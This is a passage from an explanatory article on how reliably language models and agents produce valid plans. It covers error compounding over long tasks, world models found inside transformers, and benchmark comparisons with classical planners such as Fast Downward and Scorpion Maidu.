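With 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%, the same as for the delivery recipe tried on 100 maps. For a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, *p* must be 0.9 to the power 1/100, or about 99.9%. The chance of success falls to a given level *s* when *pⁿ* = *s*, which happens after *n* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

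| Success per step | Over 5 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues point out an encouraging consequence of this formula, which people often cite as a reason why language models must fail on long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

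The formula assumes that a mistake is final, which is only partly true of plans. If the truck makes a pointless drive to London and then returns, the plan is longer but still valid. A model with a reasoning trace can also write down a bad action and replace it before giving its answer. Since only the actions in the answer count, these corrections raise *p*, and the formula still holds. The formula is wrong when *p* varies between steps or depends on what happened earlier.

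### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a version of their adding task in which the model received one word per turn and updated a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

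To find out why, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors it contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, even though the models were scored only on whether they added the new number correctly to the previous total. Larger models had the same problem. One explanation is that a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with another error.

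Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model with a trace could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. Writing a plan of that length would be harder, because the model would also have to choose the actions.

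### When a few steps cause most of the failures

If errors are independent, voting can almost eliminate them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move and gave it only the strategy and the current position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

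A lead of three votes is enough because a wrong move rarely reaches it first. If a single answer is wrong with probability *q*, the probability of this happening is about (*q*/(1 − *q*))³. For an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of getting through all the moves, compared with practically zero without voting.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake at the same step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a row in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The models again had the strategy in the prompt and made each move in a separate call. Their error rates were close to zero on most moves, but in the longer puzzles OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time, and taking more votes on those moves only confirmed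 the wrong answer.

An average error rate hides such steps. Suppose a model is perfect on 194 moves and gets one other move right 10% of the time. Its average success rate per move is 99.5%, so the formula predicts a 41% chance of completing all 195, but the real chance is 10%. Whenever reliability varies between steps, using the average value of *p* makes the formula too optimistic.

To address this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model look ahead when the votes on a move disagreed. It predicted the next eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and they took a vote among those predictions. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, giving the model a chance to revise it. With this method o4-mini could solve puzzles of 195 moves, whereas single-move calls failed beyond 143. The hard moves differed between models, so combining several models might also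 help.

### Do agents recover during long tasks?

The puzzles don't show how errors accumulate in more ordinary work, where an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) can notice a failure and try again. The research organisation METR gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

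Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the *pⁿ* formula with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a ratio between a sixth and a quarter.

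In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which every model's failure rate fell as the task progressed. This would make sense if agents were learning to recover from mistakes. METR had noticed that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat them.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's success curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. If an agent never fails at half of its tasks and has 98% reliability per step on the rest, its overall success rate is 57% after 100 steps and 51% after 200. The failure rate per step seems to fall because almost all the attempts still going are at the easy tasks, but it is constant within each task.

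Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, because *pⁿ* × *pⁿ* = *p*²*ⁿ*. This also holds on average across tasks that differ in difficulty. If the failure rate fell during a task, a single task would have to be more than twice as long to be as hard as succeeding twice. Zhao's median estimates imply that, for the most capable model in each of METR's two data releases, it would have to be only about 1.3 times as long in one release and 1.4 times in the other.

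These results give no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and some evidence that they become more likely to. The estimates assume that repeated attempts are independent and that longer tasks are not harder in ways that human completion time doesn't measure. In the newer release, they also depend on how METR obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had actually been timed on, the leading models' results were compatible with a constant failure rate.

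Estimates of the task length a model can handle are least certain at high success rates, which matter most to anyone relying on a plan. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and found that the task length for 99% success was one-twentieth as long on one curve as on the other.

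## Whether language models simulate the world internally

Language models could write plans by "approximate retrieval", as Kambhampati argues, and still simulate the world internally. One good way to predict the next line of a delivery log is to keep track of where the truck is. A network that learned to do this would have found a pattern in text that is also a model of the world.

To simulate a world as a classical planner does, a network must represent the current state and how actions change it, and its output must depend on both. Researchers can test for this by training a network on a small world whose rules they know.

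### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N NW NE E", and the networks never saw the map. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks.

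All three models seemed to have learned the streets. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a simple classifier could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from their activations.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a high share of legal moves is weak evidence of an internal world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

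Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this *compression* test, and the others scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, which contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added, at the same rate as the network's own errors, was much closer to the real one.

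Finally, they forced the taxi into detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it rated least probable. The table shows the share of trips that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Shortest, with random changes | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 51% |

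"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested transformers trained on New York taxi routes and concluded that they were "very far from recovering the true street map". It found a similar gap in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved all the paper's seating puzzles for three people but scored only 0.21 on the compression test, which checks whether a model treats sequences that lead to the same state as equivalent.

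### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and came to a different conclusion. At each token, every layer of this network holds a list of 1,600 numbers. They averaged these lists over many visits to the same intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave each intersection its own direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. To find the taxi's position on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current numbers. For 99.6% of intersections, this was correct at least 90% of the time.

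To test whether the network used this information when choosing a turn, Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi one turn from its destination and edited the activations. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the direction for another one, from which a different turn would reach the destination. In 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

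The activations also contain information about the streets. A classifier trained on them could predict which intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections excluded from its training data.

The network tracks the taxi by updating its earlier positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those positions from the activations on rides of 27 to 34 turns, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 91.7% when they kept only the last six positions, and it barely changed when they erased the earlier turns instead of the positions. A classical planner also computes each state from the previous state and an action.

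Another part of the activations, the *goal compass*, represents the direction of the destination and makes turns that way more probable. Without it, more than 99% of the network's turns were still legal, but the network's success rate on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%. The compass resembles a heuristic more than a search, because it favours turns towards the destination without checking whether the streets lead there.

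So this network represents its state, has information about how turns change that state, and uses both to choose its next turn. It learned this by predicting turns.

### How a network with a good map makes illegal turns

Even so, the network made illegal turns. It did so on 8.5% of rides in the *stress test*, which used the same kind of trips as the reconstructed map, and on 25.6% of rides with detours. Beckmann and colleagues traced these errors to overlap between the directions that represent intersections:

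1. The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a limited space. Most of the variation among their directions lies in only 244 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. The angle between a direction and its closest neighbour is 48° on average, which means that a signal for one intersection is also a signal of about two-thirds that strength for another.
2. After each turn, the network adds the direction for the current intersection to its activations. The strength of this signal varies, and other activity adds noise.
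3. A strong signal makes the right intersection stand out. At a strength of 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals, it leads its closest neighbour by about 170. At 171, the median in the worst failures, the lead is only about 57, roughly the size of the noise even in mild cases. With thousands of other intersections in the same space, noise can then push a wrong one to the top.
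4. The network favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection. If the real intersection has no street in that direction, the turn is illegal.

Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The turn is then legal at both intersections, and the network can recover the right position from earlier positions.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made many turns but is still far from its destination. Rides like those in training almost never reach this situation, since they typically start 9 turns from the destination, compared with 32 in the stress test. States with at least 60 turns made and 20 still to go made up 0.1% of states on training-type rides and 5.4% in the stress test. However, they accounted for 57% of the stress-test rides that ended in an illegal turn. A single forced detour does not particularly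 weaken the signal, but repeated detours do, because they keep the taxi far from its destination until late in the ride.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every turn, the share of stress rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of detour trips that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the position therefore explains much of the failure, but over a quarter of detour trips still failed.

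In their reanalysis, Beckmann and colleagues also found that the compression test mostly measured how often the network lost its position later, on long continuations of the routes. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations showed the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

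This defence applies only to networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the network completed none of the detour trips. The original verdict still seems right for that network, although Vafa and colleagues' classifier had read its position correctly in 91% of cases. The method researchers use evidently affects how good a map they find.

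Reliable navigation requires keeping track of position as well as having a good map. A smaller network trained on random walks had an equally readable map but made illegal turns on only 3.3% of stress rides, because it lost its position less often.

### Planners trained on different kinds of plans

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, looked for world models in a language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on plans for stacking blocks and for a simple task of delivering packages by airplane. Some copies learned from plans from a classical planner, which the paper calls optimal. Others learned from random walks, or from random walks that never returned to an earlier state. On new tasks of the same size, 97% to 100% of their plans were valid.

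Emami and colleagues then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that each predict one piece of information from the activations. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed next action was valid, regardless of which plans the model had learned from. They were less accurate on the facts that make up a state. In the block task, they could predict whether the robot arm was empty, but not reliably which block was on which. In the delivery task, the hardest fact to predict was a package's location, which determines whether anyone can load it.

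The model may evaluate actions using a shortcut that doesn't need the separate facts, or it may store the facts in a form that simple probes cannot decode. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, since probes did worst on facts that are rarely true.

Emami and colleagues found that the training data mattered more for the model's output. The model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one in about 81% of cases after training on random walks, 29% after walks without repeated states, and 9% after optimal plans. An optimal plan shows only one action for each state, so training on it makes all other actions improbable, including valid ones. Random walks show the model many valid actions that do not lead towards any particular goal.

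A low score on this test isn't necessarily a fault, because a plan needs only one good action at each step. But it does mean that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which other actions are possible. In the models trained on optimal plans, the probes could recover that information from the activations, but the probabilities did not reflect it.

However, models trained on plain random walks failed on larger tasks. The models had trained on tasks with three to five blocks, and Emami and colleagues also tested them on tasks with six to ten. Models trained on optimal plans reached the goal in 59% of six-block tasks and 6% of ten-block tasks. Those trained on plain random walks never reached it, probably in part because their training walks had at most five steps. Probes could still detect whether actions were valid in these larger tasks. A classical planner would use the same domain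 file for ten blocks as for three. Its search would take longer, but its rules would be just as accurate.

### Meanings that change during a reasoning trace

The main evidence that language models retrieve plans by association was GPT-4's failure on block-stacking tasks with misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A model that writes a reasoning trace may be able to work out what these names mean. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, using QwQ-32B, which solved 96% of ordinary four-block tasks and 35% of the same tasks with misleading names.

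Kharlapenko and colleagues gave the model 300 tasks under 15 sets of names and compared its activations. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of a trace, the activations for the same action became more alike across the sets of names. They then averaged the late activations for each action across the sets and inserted the averages near the start of new traces. This raised the model's accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names, but by much less on average.

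The model therefore represents, to some extent, what an action does as well as what it is called. But the names still strongly affected its accuracy, which ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set of names and was lowest when they suggested a different coherent activity, such as gardening. The model seems to use both pattern-finding and simulation, and the two seem to interfere with each other at times.

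### When the state becomes too large to track

Some agents write down an estimate of the world's state after each action, which is much easier to check than activations. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) compared such records with the true state in three simulated tasks: moving objects between containers, navigating rooms with locked doors, and calling software tools in the right order. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

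In the object-moving task, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run with a state size of 5 and in none with a size of 20 or more. Independent errors at a constant rate would not produce such a steep drop. Even if the true success rate at size 5 were only 97%, four times as many chances for error would only reduce it to about 89% (0.97⁴). The error rate must have risen with state size, unless the larger tasks were harder in some other way.

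Song and Cai compare this drop to water boiling, though they do not claim that it is a phase transition in the physical sense. They chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because success on it had dropped sharply in a pilot, which made the main tests more likely to show a sharp drop. Success also fell as the state grew in the other two tasks, reaching zero in the tool-calling task.

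In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the cliff where both events could be timed, the agent's record became badly wrong before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The opposite order occurred in at most 3%. We should expect roughly this pattern from an agent that chooses its actions by reading the record. Still, it shows that the fault lay in the record, and many of the invalid actions may have been reasonable choices for the world the record described.

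Song and Cai tested only small or older models, so the exact limits are probably weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The limits also didn't match the models' general ability. GPT-4o failed at a state size of about 16, while the smaller GPT-4o mini didn't fail until about 19.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent whose own model of the world is unreliable could be given a better one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with nine models that can process images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of its environment and see the result. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and pushing boxes onto target squares.

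With the simulator available, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one point for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them and had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. Results were even worse when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting.

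Agents that used the simulator often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Those that called it more often also succeeded less often, although this could be because they called it more on hard tasks. Some of the harm may come from the experiment's design. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, just as a real action does, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer turns left for the task.

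A classical planner also simulates actions, but its search algorithm determines which states to try next, stores the results and stops when it has found a plan. The agents had to do all of this themselves. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) identifies when to simulate and how to use the result as a central open problem. It also describes MCP-Cosmos, a system that improved agents' use of software tools by letting them simulate and refine a plan before carrying it out, so the poor results are not inevitable.

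### Inspecting an internal model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives some grounds for hoping that a user could extract a language model's internal model of the world and check it. The paper proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals with several stages must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that someone can recover this model by observing the agent's choices. The method offers the agent two goals and records which one it pursues. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so many such choices narrow down how probable each outcome is.

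Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the probability recovered from the agent's choices. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* stages, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction *δ* below the best possible, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often, but it can still omit rare events. Suppose the crossing to London is closed 1% of the time, and an agent handles goals of 50 stages with *δ* = 0.04. The formula allows an error of about two percentage points, so the recovered model might show the crossing as always open.

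The theorem applies to agents that meet this standard on every goal in a suitable set, and no one has shown that language models do. Richens and colleagues found that, in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, and to worlds that agents can see only in part. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model.

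A PDDL file is far easier to inspect than a network's internal map because the planner uses the same text that a person reads. Anyone who notices that the loading action lacks a precondition can add it, and the planner will then apply it in every state. Beckmann and colleagues needed the taxi's true position on thousands of rides to read the map in the taxi network, so they needed the real map first. The method of Richens and colleagues doesn't require access to activations, but it recovers only how the environment behaves, not how the agent uses that information. Someone who compared the taxi network's extracted map with the streets of Manhattan would find it almost entirely correct, but wouldn't learn from this that the network can lose track of the taxi after 60 turns.

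## How often language-model plans are valid

Researchers measure how often a language model's plans work by giving it many tasks and running each plan through a validator. Inspecting the model isn't enough, because a network can contain a nearly perfect map and still produce routes with illegal turns. Scores have risen so quickly since 2023 that a score means little unless the model is named. Scores also still depend on the kind of task and the words used to describe it.

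### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

For several years the usual test was PlanBench, which Kambhampati's group created in 2022. Its best-known part is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks, in which a robot arm restacks three to five blocks in 2 to 16 actions. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same tasks with misleading names.

In early tests, Kambhampati and colleagues found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid, and that no model solved more than 26 of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks, even with an example in the prompt. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, added a translation of the misleading names back into the ordinary ones, GPT-4 still solved only 10%. GPT-4 could already solve about a third of the ordinary tasks, so it should have improved far more if it could combine translating with planning.

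*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the usual measures of planning difficulty did not predict which tasks GPT-4 would solve. Longer tasks were not harder for GPT-4 in the way they are for a search.

Results improved in September 2024 with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write a long reasoning trace. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8% of the Mystery tasks, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks, which needed 20 to 40 actions. A constant error rate per action cannot explain this drop. Even if every ordinary task had needed only two actions, the error rate implied by 97.8% success would still give about 64% success on plans of 40 actions.

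Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld task and cost $42 per 100 tasks.

### Frontier models against competition planners

Corrêa and colleagues designed a much harder test, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Using new tasks reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

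Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common pitfalls. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The plan validator VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. "Disguised" means random strings replaced all the names, which does not affect the classical planners.

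| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a floor with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
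| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Two other strong planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 of the 360 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from April and August 2025, so most of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 came within four months. Corrêa and colleagues think this improvement is likely due to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

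The totals don't show how much the results differ between domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. The two systems also solved different tasks. Based on the domain scores, together they solved at least 279 of the 360.

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, where it must tighten several nuts, and each spanner works only once. Picking up every spanner on the way solves the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, but LAMA solved only 15, probably because its search relies on heuristics that ignore the facts an action makes false. Under such a heuristic, the agent is still at every place it has left and a used spanner still works, so the heuristic doesn't penalize walking past a spanner.

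GPT-5's longest valid plan, with 1,729 steps, was in Miconic. Tasks there can be solved by fetching each passenger in turn and taking them to their floor, which needs at most four actions per passenger. The tasks have up to 470 passengers, so plans can be long even though finding them requires little search. Writing 1,729 actions without a mistake is still impressive, because a model could make only about one error in 2,500 actions to have an even chance of doing so. But this was the longest of many successes, and GPT-5 failed on 10 other Miconic tasks.

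In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This strategy always works but can use many unnecessary moves. The comparison counted any valid plan, whether or not it was optimal. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

The comparison also gave the two kinds of system unequal resources. The planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. Seipp wrote in an abstract for the 2026 *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, that a language model is still rarely the best choice of planner.

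### Tasks in disguise

With the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer and GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none. The older argument that language models merely match familiar words therefore does not explain Gemini's results. However, Gemini's reasoning traces show that, despite the disguised names, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example because the rules described pushing things around a grid. It never identified the other four domains.

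When the tasks were disguised, Gemini had a net loss of seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it did not, which suggests that its success did not depend on recognition. Disguised tasks did require more work, and Gemini's traces sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

Some misleading names are probably harder for language models to plan with than random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent such names, rewarding it when another model failed to plan with them. They used a separate solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution. The table shows the share of valid plans when models answered in one go.

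| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, unlocking a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini, unlocking a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

In the door task, the agent only has to pick up a key and use it to open a door. Using a different task, in which the agent goes to a given object, Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what the misleading names really meant. It guessed most of them correctly and then planned well using its own translation. GPT-4 had gained little even when it was given the translation. DeepSeek-R1 could interpret the names and plan as separate steps, but it often failed when it had to do both at once.

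Neither model in this experiment is among the latest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might be less affected by such names. In ordinary use, nobody is likely to train a model to choose names that cause failures. But companies do have misleading part codes, abbreviations and inherited labels, and a test with clear names would not show how a model handles them.

### Failing with no answer and failing with a wrong one

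Scorpion Maidu is a sound planner, so it returned no plan for the 126 tasks it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have returned either no plan or an invalid one for each of the 115 tasks it failed, and Corrêa and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind. If Gemini returned a plan for every task, 32% of its plans were invalid.

Benchmarks usually report coverage, the number of tasks for which a system returns a valid plan, so a missing plan and an invalid plan count the same. Two systems can have the same coverage even though one never returns an invalid plan and the other does so a third of the time.

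Other tests suggest that language models mostly fail by giving a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Qwen 2.5-72B attempted the same 40 Blocksworld tasks several times, with more of the names replaced by meaningless tokens each time. The model never declined to answer, even as the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%.

The wrong plans also tend to fail during execution. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks in its best configuration, and 80.0% of its plans could be carried out to the end. Few of its plans therefore ran without error but missed the goal. Most of the failed plans contained an impossible action, and someone carrying them out would have discovered the problem only on reaching that action.

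Tasks with no solution make the problem worse, because any plan for them is wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding a goal condition that was incompatible with the rest. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. With random strings as names, it recognised 16 and wrote full plans for 79. It also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable tasks with such names impossible. Earlier models almost never made this error, because they almost never called a task impossible. A validator would reject the invalid plans, but it could not catch these false claims of impossibility.

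Later models more often decline requests they cannot fulfil, but the rate depends on why the request cannot be fulfilled. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models requests that they could not fulfil with the available software tools and information. GPT-5 declined 80% of those with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72% of those with contradictory requirements, 19% of those with missing information, and only 16% of those that lacked a necessary tool.

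### What 45 successes out of 45 show

GPT-5's perfect score in Spanner is evidence that it rarely fails at such tasks, and we can work out how rarely. If its true failure rate is *q*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of solving all 45 is (1 − *q*)⁴⁵. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 6.4%

When a model gets a perfect score on a large sample of tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of tasks. A higher failure rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

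| Tasks, all solved | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may well be far below the bound, but the perfect score alone does not rule out a rate of 6.4%. At that rate, someone who ran 20 plans would have a 73% chance of at least one failure. Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 tasks if none fail, or about 470 if one does.

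The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the sample. When random strings replaced the names in Spanner, GPT-5 solved 38 of 45 tasks, a failure rate of 16%. That is more than twice the bound from the first test, although the logic of the tasks was the same. No statistical formula could have predicted this from the original 45 successes. Users have to judge whether their tasks are similar enough to the sample, and even a change of names may matter.

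Sampling also limits what we can conclude from Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu. Gemini solved 21 more Childsnack tasks, so it solved at least 21 that Scorpion Maidu did not. Adding up these differences over all domains gives at least 45 tasks that only Gemini solved and at least 34 that only Scorpion Maidu solved. If a coin toss had decided each of these 79 tasks, one planner would have led by 11 or more about a quarter of the time. The results support the conclusion that the two are about equally good on this mix of tasks, but not that Gemini is better.

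Each task was attempted only once, which adds further noise to the results. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, and it is hard to see how random names could have helped.

### Newer models and other kinds of planning

Some newer models have almost solved parts of PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld and 97.5% on a disguised delivery domain. GPT-5.4 scored 33.3% and 7.3% on the same two domains. Across the four PlanBench domains tested, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%. This suggests that settings, such as how much a model reasons before answering, may matter as much as the choice of model.

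These scores are also less reliable than VAL's, because GPT-5 mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer. Such a judge can reject a valid plan that differs from the reference or accept an invalid one that resembles it.

In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla, turning on reasoning for one Qwen model raised the share of exactly correct answers from 30.9% to 80.3%. It also reduced the share of cases in which the model wrongly declined to give a plan from 41.0% to 2.0%. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 98.7% exactly right, and some of its errors came from breaking ties between options differently from the reference answer.

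Agents that plan with software tools do worse. In Agent Planning Benchmark, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan for the whole task in 74.5% of cases, and GPT-4o in 19.5%, as judged by a language model. Sun and colleagues then added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's score on the tasks in this comparison fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its score fell much less, from 85.3% to 78.7%, when it chose only the next few steps and could see the results of earlier ones. Irrelevant actions can slow a classical planner, but they cannot make it return an invalid plan.

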